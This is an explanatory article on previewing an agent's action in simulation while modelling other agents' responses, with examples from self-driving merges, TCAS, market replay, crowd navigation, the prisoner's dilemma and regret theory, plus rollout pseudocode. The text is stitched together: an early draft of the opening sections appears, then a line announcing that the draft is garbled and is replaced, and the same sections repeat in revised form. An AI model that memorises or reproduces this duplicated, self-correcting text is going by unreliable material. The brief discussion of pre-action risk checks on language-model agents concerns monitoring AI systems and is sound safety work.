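# Previewing one agent's action while the other agents respond: counterfactual safety checks in multi-agent systems

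## What a preview of an action among other agents is

A preview is a set of simulated futures that a computer runs before an agent acts. Each begins with the agent's proposed action. If other decision-makers share the environment, the simulation must also cover what they do, because the outcome depends partly on them. If too many of the simulated futures end in harm, a rule then blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one. The checked agent is the one whose action is being previewed. Papers on automated driving call it the ego vehicle, and papers on aviation call it the ownship.

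Several fields developed such checks more or less separately. *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving* (Hart and Knoll, 2020) tests a learned merging program in simulated traffic and lets it drive only if it seldom crashes there. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes TCAS, a system on large airliners that projects a climb and a descent and advises the pilot to take whichever leaves more room between the aircraft. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can forecast the price on Polymarket, a betting market, after a trader places a given order. It runs the same kind of test on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies around a map of Europe. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks language-model agents,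 programs that delete files or share documents on a user's behalf, by predicting the effect of each step before the agent carries it out.

### Agents, policies and states

An agent is anything in the environment that makes decisions, such as a driver, a trader or a program. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action, or to the probabilities of its possible actions. The state is the full situation at one moment, including parts that some agents cannot see. On a road, the state includes the position and speed of every car and whether each driver is looking up. A joint action is the combination of all the agents' actions at one step.

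The standard way to put these pieces together is the stochastic game, which *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces to Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953. Time runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some state s, every agent chooses an action at the same moment, and the joint action fixes the probabilities of the next state s′:

s′ ~ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here i means the checked agent and −i means all the other agents, so aᵢ is the checked agent's action and a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions. The symbol ~ means that the next state is drawn at random with the probabilities on the right.

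The checked agent controls only aᵢ. To know what its own action leads to, it has to average over what the others might do, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the formula for that average:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × Π πⱼ(aⱼ | s)

The sum runs over every combination a₋ᵢ of the other agents' actions, and the product runs over every other agent j, whose policy πⱼ gives the probability of its action aⱼ. The forecast therefore depends on both P, which describes how the world works (the physics of cars, the rules of a game), and the policies π, which describe how the other agents behave.

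The second ingredient can be much harder to get than the first. Ni and colleagues tested this by giving a model the same positions twice, once with every player's next move and once with only the checked agent's. In Diplomacy, a fine-tuned language model, Qwen3-8B, predicted the whole next board correctly in 65.1% of cases when it had all seven players' orders, and in 20.8% when it had one player's. In the same comparison on Polymarket, the model's accuracy on the direction of the price fell only from 65.5% to 60.2%. This is probably because a trader's own large order can move the price by itself, while one of seven Diplomacy players has little control over the whole board. How much a preview depends on information about the other agents' actions therefore varies considerably with the setting.

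If all agents choose at the same moment, none can respond to another within a single step. They respond one step later, when the checked agent's move has changed the state that the others' policies take as input. In Diplomacy, for example, players write their orders in secret, so they can't answer a surprise attack until the next phase. A preview must therefore run over several steps to show responses. One such run, from a given state to a fixed end point called the horizon, is a rollout. Because the next state and the others' choices are partly random, two rollouts from the same state can end differently, so a preview usually needs many of them.

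### Car A and car B

Suppose self-driving car A proposes to merge in front of car B, which has a human driver. With probability 0.9, B's driver is attentive, sees A coming over, and brakes. With probability 0.1, the driver is inattentive and keeps the same speed, and the cars collide. A cannot tell whether the driver is attentive. Its other option, the baseline action, is to wait behind B, which in this example never leads to a collision.

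The probabilities are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but the situation comes from *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016). They modelled a robot car beside a human driver who might be attentive or distracted, and ran a user study in which they distracted some of the drivers with cellphones. In their highway scenario, an attentive driver reacts clearly when the robot car noses into the lane, whereas a distracted one may carry on and close the distance. Not all of their attentive drivers brake. The aggressive ones speed up, which the A and B example leaves out. They write the human's policy as a function of the positions and speeds on the road, the robot's action, and a hidden variable for the driver's condition, which stays the same throughout the encounter.

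A's knowledge of that hidden variable amounts to a belief: 0.9 for attentive, 0.1 for inattentive. A preview can use the belief as it stands. At the start of each rollout the simulator draws one kind of driver, and keeps to it, since a distracted driver does not recover between one simulated step and the next. Then A merges, and B does whatever that kind of driver does. Out of 1,000 rollouts about 900 will show B braking and about 100 will show a crash. The exact figure is

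P(collision if A merges) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

against 0 if A waits. No individual merge is a tenth of a crash, of course. A merge goes either smoothly or very badly, and 0.1 expresses A's ignorance of which it will be. Sadigh and colleagues were interested in reducing that ignorance: their car edges over slightly to see how the human reacts before it commits itself. In the plain version of the example A must decide on what it already knows.

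### What the others do meanwhile

"What happens if A merges?" can mean three different things, depending on what the simulator lets B do.

A preview can show what happens if B makes the moves it would have made anyway. In this held-still preview, B follows a recording or an extension of its present motion and does not react to A. In the example, B keeps its speed, so every simulated merge ends in a crash, including the nine in ten that B would have prevented. Current driving research still uses this method. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) moves the surrounding vehicles forward assuming their controls do not change, and *CRAFT* (2026) has nearby vehicles hold their current actions for a short window while it scores the candidates for the ego vehicle. When TCAS compares a climb with a descent, it similarly projects the other aircraft along a straight line at its current vertical rate.

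Holding the other agents' behaviour fixed is defensible over very short periods. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) covers only roughly the first second after the ego vehicle changes its action, because human drivers need about a second to perceive and react, which leaves the others little time to respond. The paper also notes that a world with predetermined traffic can be run again under the alternative action, so the prediction can be compared with the result. This argument seems right for the first second of A's merge, but it no longer applies once the manoeuvre lasts longer than B's reaction time.

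The draft above breaks off in a garbled sentence and lacks markers on some source mentions. The complete section below replaces it.

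## What a preview of an action among other agents is

A preview is a set of simulated futures that a computer runs before an agent acts, each beginning with the agent's proposed action. If other decision-makers share the environment, the simulation must also include their actions, because these affect the outcome. If too many of the simulated futures end in harm, a rule at the end of the preview blocks the proposed action or replaces it with a safer one. The checked agent is the agent whose action is being previewed, known as the ego vehicle in papers on automated driving and the ownship in papers on aviation.

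Such checks appear in several fields. In automated driving, *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving* (Hart and Knoll, 2020) tested a learned merging program in simulated traffic and let it drive only if it seldom crashed there. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes TCAS, a system carried by large airliners that projects a climb and a descent and advises the pilot to take whichever leaves more room between the aircraft. In trading, *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can forecast the price on Polymarket, a betting market, after a trader places a given order. The paper ran a similar test on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. Language-model agents are programs that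 can delete files or share documents on a user's behalf, and *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) built a check that estimates the risk of each step before the agent carries it out.

### Agents, policies and states

An agent is anything in the environment that makes decisions, such as a driver, a trader or a program. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action, or to the probabilities of its possible actions. The state is the full situation at one moment, including parts that some agents cannot see. On a road, the state includes the position and speed of every car and whether each driver is looking up. A joint action is the combination of all the agents' actions at one step.

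The standard way to put these pieces together is the stochastic game, which *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces to a paper by Shapley of 1953. Time runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some state s, every agent chooses an action at the same moment, and the joint action fixes the probabilities of the next state s′:

s′ ~ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here i is the checked agent and −i is all the other agents, so aᵢ is the checked agent's action and a₋ᵢ is the others' actions. The sign ~ means that the next state is random, with the probabilities given on the right.

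The checked agent controls only aᵢ. To forecast what its own action leads to, it has to average over what the others might do, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the formula for that average:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × Π πⱼ(aⱼ | s)

The sum runs over every combination a₋ᵢ of the other agents' actions, and the product runs over every other agent j, whose policy πⱼ gives the probability of its action aⱼ. The forecast therefore depends on both P, which describes how the world works (the physics of cars, the rules of a game), and the policies π, which describe how the other agents behave.

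Predicting the other agents' policies can be much harder than predicting how the environment works, though how much a preview depends on those policies varies a good deal with the setting. Ni and colleagues had models predict the same outcomes twice, once with every agent's next action and once with only the checked agent's. In Diplomacy, a fine-tuned language model, Qwen3-8B, predicted the whole next board correctly in 65.1% of cases when it had everyone's orders and in 20.8% when it had one player's, under the same game rules. On Polymarket, the missing information made less difference. The model's accuracy on the direction of the price fell from 65.5% to 60.2%, probably because a trader's own large order can move the price by itself.

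If all agents choose at the same moment, they cannot respond to one another within a single step. The response comes one step later, when the checked agent's move has already changed the state that the other agents' policies take as input. In Diplomacy, for example, players write their orders in secret, so they cannot answer a surprise attack until a later phase of the game. A preview must therefore run over several steps to show responses. A rollout is one such run, from a given state up to a fixed end point called the horizon. Two rollouts from the same start can end differently because the next state and the other agents' choices are partly random, so a preview usually needs many rollouts.

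### Car A and car B

Suppose that car A, a self-driving car, proposes to merge in front of car B, which has a human driver. With probability 0.9, B's driver is attentive, sees A coming over, and brakes. With probability 0.1, the driver is inattentive and keeps the same speed, and the cars collide. A cannot tell whether B's driver is attentive. Its other option, the baseline action, is to wait, which never leads to a collision in this example.

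The probabilities are invented for easy arithmetic, but the situation comes from *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), in which Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues modelled a robot car beside a human driver who might be attentive or distracted. They also ran a user study in which they distracted drivers with cellphones. In their highway scenario, an attentive driver reacts clearly when the robot car edges into the lane, whereas a distracted one may keep going and close the distance. Not all of their attentive drivers brake. Aggressive ones speed up, which the A and B example leaves out. They write the human's policy as a function of the physical situation on the road, the robot's action, and a hidden variable for the driver's condition, which stays the same throughout the encounter.

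A's knowledge of that hidden variable amounts to a belief: 0.9 for attentive, 0.1 for inattentive. At the start of each rollout the simulator draws one kind of driver and keeps to it, since a distracted driver does not recover between one simulated step and the next. Then A merges, and B does whatever that kind of driver does. Out of 1,000 rollouts about 900 will show B braking and about 100 will show a crash. The exact probability is

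P(collision if A merges) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

against 0 if A waits. The 0.1 expresses A's ignorance of B as much as any danger in the road. Sadigh and colleagues wanted to reduce that ignorance: their car edges over slightly to see how the human reacts. In the plain version of the example A must decide on what it already knows.

### What the others do meanwhile

"What happens if A merges?" can mean three different things, depending on what the simulator lets B do.

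One kind of preview, the held-still preview, shows what happens if B makes the moves it would have made anyway. B's future is either a recording or an extension of its present motion, and nothing A does changes it. In the example, B keeps its speed, so every simulated merge ends in a crash, including the nine in ten where B would have prevented it. Recent driving research still uses this method. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) moves the surrounding vehicles forward on the assumption that their controls do not change, and *CRAFT* (2026) has nearby vehicles hold their current actions for a short window. TCAS works in much the same way. When it compares a climb with a descent, it assumes that the other aircraft will continue in a straight line at its current vertical rate, as Kuchar and Drumm describe.

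There is a good case for this over very short periods. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) considers only the second or so after the ego vehicle changes its action, because human drivers need about a second to perceive and react. It also gives a practical advantage, which is that researchers can replay a world with predetermined traffic under the alternative action and check the prediction against the result. The argument no longer holds once a manoeuvre lasts longer than B's reaction time, as a merge generally does.

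The question can also mean what happens if B responds as it is now disposed to respond. A preview that answers this, a reacting preview, gives B a policy instead of a list of moves. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) ask, "If I take action X, what will agent B do?", and give the example of a car that changes lanes and forces the one behind to slow down. A needs to know this before it merges, but the answer is hard to verify because there is no recording of how B would have responded to a merge that never took place. *ReactDrive* (2026), which generates video of traffic under altered ego actions, instead relies on people to judge whether the other vehicles' responses look plausible. Its videos did well in that comparison, but a plausible response may not be what the driver would have done.

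Finally, the question can mean what happens if B changes its policy. This is different from B responding under its existing policy. A driver whose policy is to brake for merging cars has not changed it by braking for one. But if drivers learn that cars like A always push in when they expect the other side to yield, some will start closing the gap, and the figure of 0.9 will be out of date. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the same distinction, noting that an agent can treat the others as part of its environment while their policies stay fixed, but that this environment keeps shifting once they learn. In the few seconds of one merge, B has time to brake but hardly time to change its policy, so fixing B's policy is a reasonable approximation there, even where fixing B's moves is not.

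### From snapshot to gate

A preview starts from a snapshot, a copy of the present state that the simulator can change without affecting the real one. The copy must include A's uncertainty about what A cannot see, which the example represents with the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

The simulator runs the proposed action in the copy. Because A keeps driving after it merges, the simulator also needs an assumption about what A does next. *XMind* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) runs each available action (change lane, speed up, slow down and so on) for one decision interval and then hands the car to a continuation policy. It tries two policies, a standard car-following rule and a rule that always takes the least risky option. *XMind* counts the action as recoverable under those traffic conditions if either policy avoids a collision.

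A preview also needs a model of each of the other agents, in the form of a policy. Hart and Knoll combine fixed and responsive policies. They take the nearest vehicles one at a time and replace each one's policy with a fixed instruction to brake, hold its speed or accelerate, whatever happens around it. The remaining vehicles keep policies that respond to traffic. With K nearby vehicles and three instructions, this makes 3K simulated worlds.

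Each rollout runs to its horizon, which was one second for Hart and Knoll and four seconds for Guo and colleagues. A harm measure then turns the rollout into a number. Both pairs of experiments used the simplest measure, which is 1 for a collision and 0 for none, though Guo and colleagues also scored near-misses by degree of risk. TCAS instead uses the vertical distance between the two aircraft at their closest point.

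The last part is the gate, the rule that turns the numbers into a decision. Hart and Knoll average the collisions over all their simulated worlds and compare the result with a threshold. The learned program drives if the average is below the threshold, and a conventional lane-following program takes over as the backup policy if it is above. Without the gate, the learned program crashed in 48% of episodes. The check by Lin and colleagues has three possible results: pass, hold and block. A hold interrupts the agent on weaker or slowly accumulating evidence. For car A, a threshold of 0.05 would block the merge and a threshold of 0.2 would allow it, and running more rollouts can't determine which threshold is right.

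Some real systems combine these parts. Lin and colleagues use one learned model both to predict a compressed version of the next state and to score its risk, with no separate model of any other person or program. The predictions reflect how others tend to behave only as far as the training records do.

### Before the action and after the accident

The word "counterfactual" covers both the check before acting and the inquiry afterwards into how things would have gone if somebody had acted differently. The two use much the same simulations, but the inquiry starts from a complete record of what happened. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* refers to this kind of inquiry when it mentions incident analysis, safety auditing and liability.

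The two differ in how much anyone knows about B. Suppose A merges, B hits it, and investigators then establish that B's driver was looking at a phone. They can conclude that there would have been no crash had A waited, and they don't need the 0.9 to do so. Before the merge, the calculation had to include the 0.9 because A had to choose one action for both kinds of driver. A crash therefore does not by itself show that the preview's risk estimate of 0.1 was wrong, and nine smooth merges in a row do not show that the risk was acceptable.

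The two activities can inform each other. After a simulated collision, Guo and colleagues step backwards through the saved states to find the last moment when some action would still have avoided it. If another action at that moment was dangerous, they store the case. Later, a language model driving the car compares its first choice with the closest stored case and reconsiders if the two conflict. The rollouts all run offline after the episode ends, so the model decides using the results of earlier simulations rather than a new preview of the traffic in front of the car.

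## Why holding the other agents still gives wrong answers

In the held-still preview of car A's merge, every rollout ends in a crash, which overstates the true risk of 0.1. The result would be the same whether B's driver were certain to brake or certain not to. Adjusting the gate doesn't help because the result carries no information about the driver, and any threshold below 1 blocks the merge whoever is driving B.

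A check that exaggerates the danger of merging lets no bad merge through, but it may leave A waiting indefinitely for a guaranteed gap, and the evasive moves A makes instead carry their own risks. Holding the other agents still can also understate the danger. If they would respond by retaliating or competing, a harmful action can look harmless.

### False alarms and the freezing robot

Frequent false alarms can leave a mobile robot stuck in a crowd. Trautman and Krause (2010) described this freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops.

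The obvious suspect is uncertainty. A typical planner forecasts each pedestrian separately, and the region where a pedestrian might be widens with every step into the future. After a few seconds the regions cover the floor. Many researchers therefore tried to make the forecasts sharper. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that this cannot work once the crowd is dense, and the argument is short. Suppose the robot has perfect forecasts and knows exactly which paths z₁, …, zₙ the n people will take. The expected cost of a robot path f, which counts its length plus penalties for collisions, then reduces to

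J(f) = c(f, z₁, …, zₙ)

Each extra person takes up some of a fixed-size room, so the robot's best remaining path gets worse as the number of people grows. Adding uncertainty can only make this worse. The mistake is to assume that other people will follow the same paths whichever path the robot takes, when real people step aside. A robot that ignores this will go all the way around a group walking shoulder to shoulder, even when they would gladly have let it through. In one of Trautman's cafeteria runs, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way.

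His remedy is to forecast the robot and the people together. He starts from the separate forecasts and multiplies them by a factor for each pair and each moment:

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two agents, h sets how much room they keep, and α lies between 0.9 and 0.99. The factor is close to 1 when the agents are far apart and falls to between 0.01 and 0.1 when they occupy the same spot. This makes futures with collisions very unlikely, and most of the remaining probability goes to futures in which everyone has moved over a little, some of which contain a path through the crowd.

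Trautman tested this in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. At densities near one person per square metre, the version that also allowed for people having several possible destinations did about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. A planner with no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. So the pessimistic forecasts did not make the robot safer, probably because a robot that can find no clear path makes abrupt detours among people who don't expect them.

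The same thing happens to merging cars. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, built five planners on one learned traffic predictor and ran them in the nuPlan driving simulator, against drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. One planner forecast the other vehicles first and used that forecast for every path it considered. This is more sophisticated than assuming constant speed, but the forecast still does not respond to the path. It completed 37.5% of merges into an adjacent lane. The full method, which made new forecasts for each candidate path and kept several possible reactions in play, completed 75%. (The paper gives 20 runs per scenario, which doesn't fit, since 37.5% of 20 is seven and a half merges.)

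Letting the other agents respond improves a preview only if it also includes the possibility that some won't. In the on-ramp tests, the planner with fixed forecasts drove slowly and kept large distances but still collided in 10% of runs. The full method had no collisions, but three simpler planners that let the others react collided in 15% to 25% of runs. Mustafa and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence that the other driver would yield. With 20 runs each, the gap between 10% and 15% is a single crash, so the ranking is shaky, but the example of A and B illustrates the mechanism. One of the three planners used only each driver's most likely reaction. B's most likely reaction is to brake, so a preview built that way would put the risk of the merge at 0. That is also wrong, and underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. Trautman gives a similar warning about robots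 that assume everybody will give way.

### Missed harm

The opposite error is easiest to work out in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means it cooperates in the first round and then copies the checked agent's previous move. The two cooperated in all ten rounds of their first match and earned 30 points each. Before the next ten-round match, the checked agent previews a plan to defect in every round.

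- With the opponent's recorded moves replayed: 10 × 5 = 50 points.
- With the opponent responding: 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points.
- With continued cooperation: 10 × 3 = 30 points.

A preview that holds the opponent's actions fixed predicts a gain of 20 points from a plan that actually loses 16. The prediction is wrong because the preview repeats ten cooperative moves that the opponent would have made only in return for cooperation.

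A preview in which the other agent responds can make the same mistake if it stops too early. Over k rounds, constant defection earns 5 + (k − 1) points and constant cooperation earns 3k. Defection leads 5 to 3 after one round, the two tie at 6 after two rounds, and cooperation leads from the third round on. A preview of this game therefore needs an opponent that responds and a horizon of at least three rounds to rank the two plans correctly.

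Suppose a traffic recording shows B leaving a gap just long enough for A. If the preview replays B's recorded motion, A moves into the gap safely every time. But Sadigh and colleagues describe aggressive drivers who speed up when a car edges over. If B's driver is one of them, the gap closes while A is moving into it. Holding B to the recording can therefore produce either a false alarm or a missed harm for the same manoeuvre in front of the same car, depending on whether the driver's response would prevent the crash or cause it, so adding or subtracting a safety margin is not a general fix.

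### External regret and policy regret

The theory of online learning has a precise version of this distinction. A player acts for T rounds. In round t it chooses an action Xₜ, suffers a loss between 0 and 1, and observes only that loss. Whatever sets the losses goes by the name of the adversary, though it need not be hostile. An adaptive adversary can make the loss in each round depend on everything the player has done so far, so the loss function fₜ takes the whole sequence X₁, …, Xₜ as its input. Regret is the player's loss minus the loss of the best alternative, and there are two ways to work out what an alternative would have cost. For alternatives that repeat one action y throughout, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define them in effect as follows:

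external regret = E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)]

policy regret = E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

E is the average over the player's own random choices, and the sums run over the T rounds. External regret, the standard measure, replaces only the current action with y and leaves the history unchanged. It describes an impossible match, in which the adversary responds to the player's actual moves while the player makes different ones. A preview that holds the other agents still simulates this same match. Policy regret also puts y into the history, so the adversary responds to y.

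In the prisoner's dilemma, with points in place of losses, the two measures rank cooperation and defection in opposite order. A player who cooperated for all ten rounds has an external regret of 50 − 30 = 20 and a policy regret of 0. A player who defected for all ten rounds scored 14 against an opponent who cooperated once and then defected nine times. Cooperation would have scored 3 against those same moves, so the defector's external regret is 0, but its policy regret is 30 − 14 = 16. External regret, the standard measure, is 0 here because the player's own defection led the opponent to defect, which lowered the score that cooperation is credited with. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that exploits this as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

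*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that, against some adversaries, any play that keeps external regret low makes policy regret high, and vice versa. A long match against tit-for-tat is one such case. Each act of cooperation earns one or two points less than defection would have earned against the same opposing move, so a player with low external regret can cooperate only rarely. But a player who rarely cooperates averages about 1 point a round, while steady cooperation would bring 3.

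In general, a player can't learn to keep its policy regret low. The 2012 paper proves that for every player there is an adaptive adversary against which policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, so the average regret per round never shrinks to zero. The proof needs only one irreversible mistake. Take an action y that the player chooses in the first round with some probability p above zero. The adversary assigns zero loss in that round. If the first action was y, it assigns a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the player does. Otherwise it assigns zero loss in every later round. The player's expected loss is then about pT, while constant play of any other action would have led to zero loss. The player can't learn to avoid y because it chooses its first action before it has observed any losses. External regret stays at zero because, within each round, every action would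 have led to the same loss.

The result changes if the adversary's memory is limited to the player's last m actions. The player can then repeat each action for a block of more than m rounds and learn only from the block's average loss. Earlier actions can still affect the first m rounds of a block, but the remaining rounds show how the adversary responds when the player keeps repeating the action. With a fixed list of actions, this method keeps policy regret over T rounds to the order of T^(2/3), so average regret per round falls towards zero as T grows. Tit-for-tat responds only to the player's last action, so m = 1. In blocks of five, defection averages at most (5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.8 points and cooperation at least (0 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 5 = 2.4, so comparing block averages correctly ranks cooperation above defection, which comparing single rounds does not.

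These theorems concern an agent that learns by acting, with no model of its adversary. An agent with a good preview can avoid the fatal first move by trying it in simulation, but only if the simulation already includes the adversary's response.

### Measured differences in markets and traffic

Finance routinely uses the held-still method, calling it backtesting or market replay. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) compares it with a responsive market in the same simulator. For the replay, one program resubmitted an hour of real orders, an exchange program matched buyers with sellers, and an experimental trader added one large order, twice the size of the best available offer. The researchers ran this separately for 100 purchases and 100 sales. The price jumped and then drifted back towards the path it had followed without the extra order, returning fully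 after sales but only coming close after purchases, without settling there.

For the responsive market, they replaced the recording with 100 simple artificial traders, each with a noisy estimate of the stock's value. They ran every simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the large order and once without, so any difference between the two runs had to come from the order. Across 100 such pairs, the price settled at a new level instead of returning to its old path.

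The replay did respond in part, because the exchange program matched the large order against the recorded ones, which used up offers and moved the price at once. In the terms of the stochastic game, only the rules P responded in the replay, whereas the traders' policies π also responded in the interactive market. Balch and colleagues give three reasons why the effect lasted in the interactive market: the order had thinned out the offers near the current price, it had changed the other traders' holdings and therefore how much they valued another share, and some traders look at the current quotes, which had moved, to decide whether to accept the going price.

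The difference matters a lot for a pension fund that sells a large holding in slices. In replay, the price appears to recover between slices, but the recovery comes from orders that traders placed in a market where the fund had not sold anything. If the fund's sales would actually keep the price down, replay misses that harm. It is less certain that the interactive simulation gets the size of the effect right, because its traders are artificial and the large order in that experiment took everything within 1% of the best price, so the order itself differed between the two set-ups. Balch and colleagues think a lasting shift agrees better with existing models of market impact, but they don't call either method more realistic, since nobody can rerun a real market without the order.

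*ForSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) varies only how the other vehicles are treated, so its comparison is cleaner, though it measures something slightly different. The study trains the background vehicles around a self-driving car in the CARLA simulator. Each background vehicle's policy proposes several paths, a rollout tests each one, and training shifts the policy towards the paths that score better than the rest. During these rollouts, the other vehicles either keep their current action, follow a forecast made once at the start, or follow a forecast that a predictor renews at every simulated step. Only the last method lets them react. The table shows how the trained vehicles behave, with the spread across three random seeds.

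| Other vehicles during the rollouts | Collisions per km | Off-road rate | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their current action | 4.97 ± 1.57 | 0.91 ± 0.30 | 1129 ± 96 |
| Follow one forecast | 3.41 ± 1.44 | 2.31 ± 0.29 | 1170 ± 29 |
| Follow a forecast renewed at each step | 3.95 ± 1.57 | 0.34 ± 0.31 | 1005 ± 32 |

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, vehicles trained on reacting rollouts clearly drove off the road less, but they also made the least progress. The single forecast, which does not react, led to the fewest collisions, but with three seeds and spreads this wide, the collision figures are too uncertain to separate the methods. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that reacting rollouts make the vehicles substantially safer while preserving efficiency. The experiment also measures how well vehicles drive after training on the rollouts, rather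 than whether the rollouts correctly predicted what other vehicles would do, so it is only indirect evidence about previews that decide whether to allow an action.

### When holding the others still is good enough

A preview that holds the other agents still misses no response if everyone moves at once and nothing after that step matters. In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, such a preview correctly gives 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating. The best plan against tit-for-tat over ten rounds is to cooperate nine times and then defect, for 32 points. In round nine the same calculation is wrong, because the opponent still has a move left. The real encounter has to end at that step, since cutting the preview's horizon to one step only hides the later responses. Even for a single step, the preview has to get the others' simultaneous moves right, which the Diplomacy forecasts mentioned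 earlier show can be hard.

Holding still also works if the others would respond only slightly. Suppose that at each step, whatever has happened so far, the checked agent's action shifts at most a fraction ε of the probability from some of the others' moves to different ones. Then the held-still and reacting futures have a chance of at most ε of parting ways at each step, and over H steps

| P(harm, others held still) − P(harm, others responding) | ≤ Hε

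With ε = 0.001 and 20 steps, the two estimates differ by at most 0.02, which is unlikely to change a decision at a threshold of 0.2. At the other extreme, the merge changes what B does with probability 0.9, and the two estimates, 1 and 0.1, are 0.9 apart. In the replayed market, larger orders moved the price further and the price took longer to recover, so replay probably works better for a small trader than for a large fund. A held-still preview cannot be used to estimate ε. That requires data in which the checked agent acted differently and the others had a chance to respond.

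Arora and colleagues (2018) have a related result for repeated games. They call a learning algorithm stable if changing the opponent's last few moves changes its own choices only a little on average. If both players use stable algorithms with low external regret, their policy regret is also low, so the two measures no longer conflict. Several standard learning algorithms meet these conditions, but tit-for-tat doesn't, because one changed move from the other player reverses its next one. The guarantee covers averages over many rounds, so it doesn't apply to a single merge.

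The others also cannot respond to an action that never reaches them. Regret theory calls this case an oblivious adversary. Its losses depend only on the current action, so external and policy regret are equal. B's distracted driver is an example, so holding that driver's speed constant is the correct model. But hiding the action may not be enough, because its effects can still reach the others. In the market simulation, the artificial traders had no information about who had placed the large order, but they still responded to the changed prices.

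A recording of the other agents works as long as the checked agent does what it did in the recording. For self-driving cars, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *ReactSim-Bench* that replayed traffic is then as close to real behaviour as a simulator can get. They also selected 2,636 scenarios in which the car departed from its recorded path and came into conflict with other traffic, and replay produced at least one collision in 83.46% of them. Because of that selection, the figure does not estimate how often replay fails on ordinary roads. But a preview tests actions that the agent has not yet taken, so its recordings will often show the agent doing something else.

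## How the rollouts are run, step by step

A reacting preview starts two simulations from the same copy of the present, one with the proposed action and one with the baseline action. The program repeats this many times and compares how often each action leads to harm. In outline, for n pairs of rollouts of H steps each:

```
 1  repeat n times:
 2      start = copy of the present state, unknown parts drawn from belief
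 3      u = fresh random numbers
 4      for x in (proposed action, baseline action):
 5          s = copy of start
 6          for t = 0 to H - 1:
 7              checked agent: x if t = 0, otherwise its continuation policy
 8              each other agent: its policy, given what it sees and remembers
 9              s = next state, given all the actions and u
10          add any harm in this rollout to total[x]
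11  return total[proposed] / n and total[baseline] / n
```

For car A, line 11 returns about 0.1 for merging and 0 for waiting. The inner loop unavoidably takes most of the computing time. *CausalFlow* (2026) notes that, for language-model agents, changing one step means re-executing every later step. Because the policies are partly random, the change shifts the whole distribution of outcomes, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) measures the effect as that shift.

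### Copying the state

Line 2 has to copy whatever can affect what happens next, including the other agents' memories and beliefs. Suppose the checked agent is playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat and has just defected. The opponent will defect in the next round. But if the simulator copies only the scores and restarts the opponent's program, the program will cooperate first, as it does in any new match. The preview will then predict 5 points for a second defection that would actually earn 1.

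The simulator should draw B's driver from A's belief again for each rollout. If it drew one driver at the start and used that driver in all 200 rollouts, the results would be identical and the estimated risk would be either 0 or 1. That agreement could easily be mistaken for strong evidence.

### Everyone's later moves

The proposed action takes up only one step, so the result also depends on what the checked agent does in the remaining H − 1. Reinforcement learning has a standard quantity for this, which Weinberg (2025) gives in *MACIE* as

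Q^π(s, a) = E_π[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The action value Qπ(s, a) is the expected total of future rewards Gₜ, with later rewards counting for less, if the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. A preview estimates the same quantity with harm in place of reward, so the risk of an action depends on the policy the agent follows afterward. If A keeps watching B during the merge and pulls back in half the cases where B does not brake, the risk of merging falls from 0.1 to 0.05, even though the proposed action and the drivers are the same.

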